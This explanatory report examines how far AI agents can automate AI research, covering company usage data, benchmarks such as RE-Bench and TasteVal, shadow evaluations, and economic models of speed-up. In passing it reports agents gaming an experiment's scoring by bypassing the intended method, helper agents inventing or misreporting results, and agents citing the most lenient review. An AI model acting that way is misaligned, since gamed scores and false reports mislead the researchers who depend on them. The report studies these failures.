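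Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. They judge code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. The second criterion is harder to measure, and it matters more over time because researchers constantly adapt old code to new experiments.

Anthropic reports that human review of all this code is now a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the tool on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs.

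### How often agents finish a task

Lines of code are a poor measure of whether an agent did what somebody wanted, so both companies use AI to review records of real work and classify the outcomes. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, rose from about 26% to 76% over the six months to May 2026.

OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, measured by how long a task would take a person. But agents still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

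The two results are not directly comparable because the companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. OpenAI counts tasks completed with human help as successes and reports the interventions separately. A task that an agent finished after two corrections would be a success under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

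Both figures come from tasks researchers chose to give an agent, not from a controlled test, and researchers tend to hold back tasks they think it will fail. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Those may well include more exploratory research, where it can take months to learn whether an answer was right. Anthropic uses another copy of Claude to judge the outcomes, and that copy may overlook the same mistakes as the agent.

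These limits also apply to OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system would be around level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In the partial-credit example, it could write the grader and do the six runs once somebody had specified the comparison. The definition does not require it to propose partial credit or to decide whether the result is good enough.

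The phrase "can carry out" also allows for a good deal of human help. The 4-to-8-hour tasks that so often needed intervention are shorter than the longest tasks in the definition. A person who steps in once during a day's work may still save most of a day, but has to notice that the agent needs help. That is easy enough with one agent but much harder with four or more, which a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run at the same time.

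### Tests with a fixed goal

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems by giving every participant the same task, starting point and scoring method. An influential early one came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) set seven research engineering problems for AI agents and human experts. One was to speed up a kernel, a small routine that runs on a graphics chip. Others were to repair a damaged part of a model and to fine-tune GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. Each participant got a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful chips, and a way to check their score.

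The human results came from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts made measurable progress in 82% of the attempts, and in 24% they matched or beat a strong solution the designers had prepared. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time.

The outcome depended on how much time each side had. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

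Wijk and colleagues found that agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On one problem, both models found kernels that beat those of all nine experts who had tried it. Making many quick attempts helps when a program can immediately pick out the best one. People made better use of longer periods, perhaps because they learned more from failed attempts.

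METR has also measured AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic cites METR results showing that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. A 50% success rate is low for unsupervised work, although Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80%.

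Epoch AI objects that these tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult. Fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million-line codebase, with no clear test of success. A task can take 16 hours without being messy in this way.

Older benchmarks have become too easy to be very useful. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Reproducing results is a real part of research, but the paper already gives the procedure and the expected results.

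Anthropic gives every new model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

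This is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at a common kind of research work, in which it changes the code, times it, and tries again. But the factor of 52 is not a forecast for real training because, as Anthropic points out, the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers at large companies have already spent years removing waste from their main training code. AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1% when it worked on part of Google's real training software. Routines that do well in isolation can also disappoint in use, as Srikanth and colleagues found when they put their agents' chip routines inside a real training program.

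A broader experiment gave agents control over the choice of method. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the fraction of a gap that they closed:

(score reached − score of the weak supervisor) / (score of the strong model trained on correct answers − score of the weak supervisor).

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They formed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

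The agents worked many more hours than the two researchers, so the experiment does not compare skill hour for hour. It does suggest that in some research a company can replace a few weeks of skilled labour with a larger amount of agents' time. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic releases. In the terms of Epoch AI's list, the agents did nearly all of Design, Build and Run for one project, but people had made the project measurable by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rule, which are part of Decide.

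### How one task can hold up the others

Drexler expected people to automate AI research piece by piece, and these measurements mostly fit that. Automation advanced first in coding and troubleshooting, soon after in running experiments, and much less in planning, so rating each task separately is more useful than giving one number for the whole process.

The tasks still depend on one another. OpenAI writes that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any point "can constrain the entire loop". In the partial-credit example, if the grader counts crashed tests as passes and nobody notices, the team will recommend a change that makes the model worse, even if all six runs go smoothly and the analysis is careful.

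Small failure rates can compound over many steps. Suppose an improvement has to get through the six phases, an agent does each one correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody catches them. The chance of success is then p⁶. If p is 76%, which is Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks at Anthropic, that chance is about 19%. If p is 95%, it is about 74%. With 60 separate tasks, 99% reliability on each gives about a 55% chance of finishing them all without an error.

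Real research does better than this because people and tests catch many of the errors, and the team can repeat a failed step. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how good the checks are. AI can help with checking, as Anthropic's automated reviewer does, but a model that reviews its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it, so errors in the work and errors in the review are not fully independent. Some errors also take much longer to find. A faulty evaluation can mislead a team for months, whereas a team notices within seconds that a program will not start.

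A step can also hold up the process without failing, just by being slow. Anthropic's engineers now receive more code than they can comfortably review, and its staff have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and thinks compute may matter more too. An average across a task list doesn't show these delays. A company could raise 59 of 60 tasks to level 5 and still have to wait for a person to do the sixtieth. With partial credit, agents might write the grader in an hour and finish the six training runs overnight, but someone would still have to decide whether three small models were enough evidence to put the new rule into the next large run.

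## Choosing research questions and judging results

An agent that tries to speed up a training script learns within minutes whether it has succeeded. A team that wants to know why its models stop learning from hard tasks may work for weeks before it can tell whether its approach is working, and it has to choose its own measure of success. It could track the share of hard tasks solved, the variety of the model's attempts, or how well the gains carry over to new tasks, and these measures may give conflicting results. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that even if AI could do every research task that has a numerical score, people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

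Research judgement involves at least four skills: proposing ideas worth testing, designing experiments that could settle them, abandoning approaches that have failed, and deciding which results to believe.

These skills depend on one another. Whether to abandon an idea, for example, depends on how good the experiment was. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has an even chance of being right, and the planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test is large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability that the idea is right to

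0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 10%.

If the test is so small that it would detect a real effect only 40% of the time, the same negative result lowers the probability to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 39%.

It is reasonable to drop the idea in the first case and premature in the second.

### Two questions with no answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested all four skills together. The Princeton-led team gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was designed for. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which researchers from the original study graded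 as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the human study.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. The researchers had to patch one bug in the scaffold. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

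The authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6, and the detection paper scored 1, the lowest possible mark. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the original authors.

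Kirgis and his co-authors list several reasons for caution. They studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. The team published the reviews, and the logs for one of the papers, so that others could check.

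The scaffold might also have held the agents back. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who thought a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detection question to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. This agent found a better dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways. They could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

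### Proposing ideas

The agents had trouble mainly when their first ideas failed and they needed better ones. The original researchers found those first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

A much larger test suggests that models are better at general directions than at specific plans. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models literature ending in 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models did about as well as the human research communities at picking broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison measures how closely models predict what researchers will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

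Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can produce a research result instead of a proposal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), recent frontier models had to invent a training method that matched the gains of one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The frontier models used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

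InnovationEval is also at an early stage and uses a single human method as its standard. This standard is demanding because the method was a published success, while failed human projects did not become papers to compare with. But a self-improving system would have to produce such successes at least occasionally, so the shortfall matters even if most human researchers would also have missed the target.

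Researchers also have to choose between ideas proposed by other people or AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers had scored the proposals, and the models had to predict which one in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Almost all the models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within two standard deviations of chance. Baig, Joren and Benton think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

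Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements that people felt strongly about. It reached 77% after Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points out of five. The test therefore contains the cases on which people agree most. The models still did poorly on them, although with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

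Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a judgment is right, since nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing. One commenter on the online summary of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and complained that Fable 5 could not search the web. Both the people and Fable 5 might have judged better with more time.

A bias towards approval can make things worse. One part of *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether machine-learning proposals were sound with those of experts. With an ordinary prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that the experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A stricter prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. A laboratory that used such a model to filter ideas would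 waste computing power on bad projects or lose good ones, depending on the prompt.

### Designing experiments

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, they had the model under test describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, always running on Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The 24 experts had the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics chip, but could not use AI to design their experiments.

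The main measure is a compute multiplier:

chip-hours the best expert attempt needed to reach a score / chip-hours the model needed to reach the same score.

A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the expert's result in half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The standard was high, because at least two experts attempted each problem and only the best attempt counted.

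Most of this success came from using known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no major component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the human submissions. About three-quarters of the human submissions combined existing techniques, roughly the same share as in the better AI runs. So this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people, and may just mean that doing well in 40 hours doesn't require inventing anything.

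Anthropic had already tested agents on a problem of this kind in the April 2026 experiment on weak supervisors. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers had closed 23%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, shared their findings on a forum and sent their methods to a server that returned a score. The two researchers had spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work.

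People had also given each agent a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these prompts, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still closed nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. When people gave more detailed instructions, prescribing a sequence of steps, the agents did worse than when they were free to try small experiments before committing to large ones. So the agents planned their own experiments competently but needed outside help to keep their ideas varied.

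In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors extended this work to more problems. According to Anthropic, Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks of common faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The Claude agents reduced ten such faults in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The method that reduced deception also worked when the model's behaviour was audited separately over long conversations, and when the method was applied to a model 4.5 times as large. That makes it less likely that the agents had just exploited one benchmark. But the comparison with the researchers sets the agents' best ideas against the average human idea, which favours whichever side can test more ideas and discard the failures.

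### Abandoning dead ends

The agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned ideas too early but stayed with projects for too long. The one working on detection tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left to design better tests or look for a new approach, but it spent them on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to find did not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this a fallacy of "proof by example".

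The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It saw some encouraging results from the first method after five hours and never tried the others. David Africa, who graded its paper, wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use them.

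The task may explain part of this behaviour. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which gave them a reason to turn a failed project into a negative finding. But they had the time and money to start again, and could have created a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They rarely did so, although they often created agents for other jobs.

Anthropic has some evidence that models can recognise a wrong turn. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person working with Claude took a detour that turned out to be a mistake. It then asked models to propose the next step, and a judge compared their answers with what the person did. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave the better answer 51% of the time. By the following spring, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

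The sample contains only moments when the researcher chose badly, so those figures don't show that the model has better judgement than a researcher. Suppose researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, and the model would do better at 64% of those. It would improve 6.4% of all decisions, but it could cancel that gain by doing worse at one in fourteen of the others. The test can't show whether that would happen, because it includes no decisions that the researchers got right. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same cases, although each figure has a sampling error of about eight points either way.

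A model may also be able to notice detours in other people's work but not in its own. In the Anthropic test, a model looks at someone else's work and picks one step. In a shadow evaluation, the agent would have had to reject days of its own work, which made up most of the text it was reading when it decided.

### Deciding what to believe

The shadow evaluations separated the ability to criticise work from the ability to act on criticism. The agents could send drafts to their own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found. For example, it objected that the failure of six detectors did not show that no detector would work.

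The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, without changing the experiments. The reviews listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One of the outside tools was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports. The reviewer itself was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

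Kirgis and colleagues read the two agents' logs and code and found no attempt to misrepresent a result to make the paper more appealing. Both agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the data contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Owen and Bye are less reassuring about InnovationEval, and warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" when it has not yet automated research.

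Experts are still better than AI models at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the most successful people began by running the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance. They later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the random parts of a training run). It also tended to test several changes in one experiment, which makes it harder to tell which of them helped.

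Anthropic's April experiment had a related problem on a larger scale. The agents' best method, developed on chat tasks, also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where the human method closed half as much. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea at that scale and scored it in a simple way, so the failure may be weak evidence about the agents' other methods. It does suggest that agents exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, which they could not detect from the score they were given.

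Some of the agents' solutions were not research. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to get a model to predict whether code was correct, but ran the code against some tests instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Both methods scored well, and it took a person who knew the experiment's purpose to see that they did not serve it.

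### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't fully explain these mixed results, because Opus 4.8 produced both strong and weak ones. In a shadow evaluation, it wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, it had a compute multiplier of 0.84, nearly as efficient as the best human attempts, though with a wide margin of error. The tests differ more in how much people decided in advance than in which models they used.

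| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The problem, the score and rough starting points | Methods and experiments | 97% of the gap closed, against 23% by people |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The problem, the data, the score and a coding agent | Experiments and how to read them | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts |
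| Owen and Bye | A human method's gain as the target | A new method | 15% of that gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Methods, data, measures and when to stop | Both papers rejected |

A system with poor judgement can make up for it by trying many ideas, provided it can score them reliably. If only one idea in a hundred is good, an agent that tries 300 has a 95% chance of trying at least one good one, and a perfect test will identify it. But if the test also passes 5% of bad ideas, about 15 bad ideas will pass along with the expected three good ones. Telling them apart then takes the judgement that the many attempts were supposed to replace.

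Anthropic similarly suggests, based on its experiment, that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. The bottleneck would then move from having ideas to evaluating them. Its technical report on the work describes the important job as finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting, which means learning tricks that work only on the test. Choosing such measures also requires research judgement, so part of the problem has moved to the people who design the tests.

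Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters. For four of their eight problems, they hid the scoring method and the data used to measure progress, so the models had to guess what a good result would look like. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The multiplier of Opus 4.5, which was much lower to begin with, fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figures probably underestimate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. If the estimates are roughly right, these models are less efficient without a score but not useless.

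A visible score doesn't guarantee success either. InnovationEval also scores performance, and the agents still fell far short, perhaps because they needed a new method, while in the other two scored tests they could get far by combining and adjusting known ones. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a comparable split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

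It is unclear how much of frontier AI development needs the open-ended research that the shadow evaluations tested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect rapid progress on narrow goals such as efficiency but do not think that raising scores on fixed metrics will lead to broad self-improvement. Anthropic says most of its own progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, which suggests that much of frontier development may not need an original research paper. Even then, somebody has to notice when a familiar measure no longer tracks what the company wants.

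### A trainable skill or a lasting gap

Experimental design is improving quickly, mainly because recent models reach good results much faster. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how soon the model reached it, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth has not sped up.

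The same research also tested whether models can predict an experiment's score before anyone runs it, which would avoid the need to run it. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score would match the previous one and making the best prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate of improvement, models would not close 90% of the gap until around October 2030.

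More thinking also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions for stopping an experiment. Supervisors teach students these habits, and the model already had them in some form, since it adopted them without further training. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4 and its cost by 53%, though the margin of error for the multiplier includes no improvement.

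Developers are beginning to train models directly for judgement. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes Faraday, a small model with 27 billion weights that directs experiments and leaves the programming to OpenAI's Codex. Its developers removed individual results from 100 scientific papers to make 310 tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward Faraday for designing experiments that filled the gaps well. The training improved its performance, which suggests that designing experiments is partly a trainable skill. But because the gaps came from published papers, Faraday did not have to work out which questions were worth asking.

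Choosing the question is harder to train because it is hard to find a reward for it. *Today's Overview* (2026), a summary of AI research, describes one attempt that used citations. Developers trained a judge to predict which papers would have more impact, then used it to reward another model for promising ideas. The judge reportedly outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and also worked for later years and unfamiliar fields. But citations partly measure popularity, so a model trained this way may learn to propose ideas that are already fashionable. It would probably undervalue an idea like the brain-inspired algorithm Byrnes hopes for, which he expects to look unimpressive for years.

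An AI reviewer could provide another kind of reward. The reviewer in the shadow evaluations was better at finding faults than the agents were at fixing them, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable reviewer to train better researchers. They can't tell whether theirs is reliable, though, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Training against a flawed reviewer would encourage papers that satisfy the reviewer without being better, much as self-modifying programs learned to exploit their evaluators.

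A more basic difficulty is getting feedback. A model can attempt thousands of programming tasks in a day and find out immediately which ones it solved. Evaluating a choice of research direction may take weeks of work and a large amount of compute, and even then nobody knows what the rejected directions would have produced. People face the same difficulty but still develop research judgement from a fairly small number of projects. So slow feedback need not be a permanent barrier, but it may make models' research judgement improve more slowly than their coding did.

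Tests of the newest models do not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its index of general capability. These tasks are not frontier AI development, but the results show again that a model can score high on benchmarks and still produce work an employer would not accept.

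On this evidence, AI systems seem to be quickly getting better at designing experiments for a given problem, and on small problems they may already be better than good human researchers. It is much less certain whether they can learn to choose the problem, because the tests so far mostly compare their choices with human opinions or with papers that people later wrote. A better test would be to let models and researchers each choose several questions, fund all the questions equally, and see which ones led to better AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with newer models, which would at least show whether agents have become better at recognising a failed line of research while they still have time to try another.

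## How faster tasks translate into faster AI progress

AI agents already do much of the coding and experimenting at the leading companies, while people still choose most of the questions and decide which results to trust. Making the agents' work many times faster may speed up overall AI progress by much less. The difference depends mainly on how much of the work stays slow and whether companies have enough chips and data to use the extra research.

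### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a program helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes time T, and AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the project now takes

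(1 − p)T + pT/s.

Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If the tasks that take up 80% of research time run 50 times faster and the rest are unchanged, the overall speed-up, S, is 1 / (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. Even if those tasks took no time, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to 5.

Once AI is this fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speedup. Doubling its speed from 50 to 100 times raises the overall speedup only from 4.6 to 4.8 times. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining work at the original speed, the overall speedup rises to 8.5 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a model of economic growth. In that model, better technology both gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can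 do. The limit in Amdahl's law can therefore rise, but only when AI can do work that it could not do before.

### Moving people to the remaining tasks

A company gets the full speedup predicted by Amdahl's law only if people spend the time they save on the slow tasks. Suppose a team has 100 people, of whom 80 write code and 20 choose experiments and interpret results. If coding becomes 50 times as fast and nobody changes jobs, the team finishes no more projects than before, because the other 20 can't plan and interpret any more of them. If people can switch jobs freely, about 7 can do all the coding while the other 93 do everything else, and the team finishes 4.6 times as many projects, as Amdahl's law predicts.

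A fourfold productivity gain could benefit a company as much as having all its employees work four times as fast, or as much as having four times as many employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) argues that the second is worth much less. Extra employees help less because many good engineers lack the judgement to choose experiments, and five people choosing together do not choose five times as well as one.

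But a team can also change how it does research. When code is nearly free, researchers can build ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another in this way. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa (2026) gives a formula for the overall speed-up, U, of a researcher who divides time between coding and other work as well as possible:

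U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. If the elasticity σ is 0, a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With the numbers from the example, U is 4.6 when σ is 0, about 10 when σ is 0.5, and about 23 as σ approaches 1. Even limited flexibility in these proportions can therefore more than double the gain.

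Kwa used this model to interpret the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. He assumed that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers could only double the time they spend on other work. An eightfold rise means that the proportion is flexible, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

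If the new code is as useful as the old, researchers get about 2.8 times as much done. This result barely changes with the elasticity, rising from 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 2.91 at 2. If the elasticity is low, coding must have become extremely fast for researchers to produce so much code, and they gain by spending the saved time on other work. A smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code when the elasticity is high, but each extra line is worth more.

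The assumption about usefulness is much less certain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, though that estimate was very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has grown longer per task by the same factor, and AI helps least with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion.

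### Compute as a second input

Researchers who work faster soon have more ideas than they have the compute to test. Labour and compute can replace each other to some extent. For example, researchers may learn as much from one carefully designed experiment as from three careless ones, which saves compute. But some ideas behave differently in large models, so researchers still need to test them at that scale.

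Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. It takes a weighted average of the two inputs, and the elasticity determines how badly a shortage of one holds back the total. Let K be research compute and L research labour, each measured relative to today. Research output is

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). With an elasticity below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra labour is worth little without more compute. Above 1 they are substitutes.

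Suppose research labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies labour by ten. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times its original level. If the elasticity is 1, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The gap between the two cases grows without limit as labour increases.

| Elasticity | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Output with unlimited labour |
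|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

A company with an elasticity of 0.5 could replace its research staff with a million copies of its best scientist and still not triple its research output without more chips. But companies do keep buying chips. With a weight of 0.45 on compute and an elasticity of 1, which Kwa uses for a rough calculation, tripling compute multiplies research output by about 1.6 even if labour stays the same.

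### Attempts to estimate the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

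In the first model, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra compute.

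The two models give different results because they measure compute differently. The first counts raw calculations, while the second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Suppose that calculations become ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as many. Raw compute is then cheaper, but an experiment at the largest scale costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as prices changed. By the first measure, that share grew as compute became cheaper, which suggests substitution. By the second, it grew as compute became more expensive, as it would if companies could not do without it.

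The data are too weak to settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second model, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

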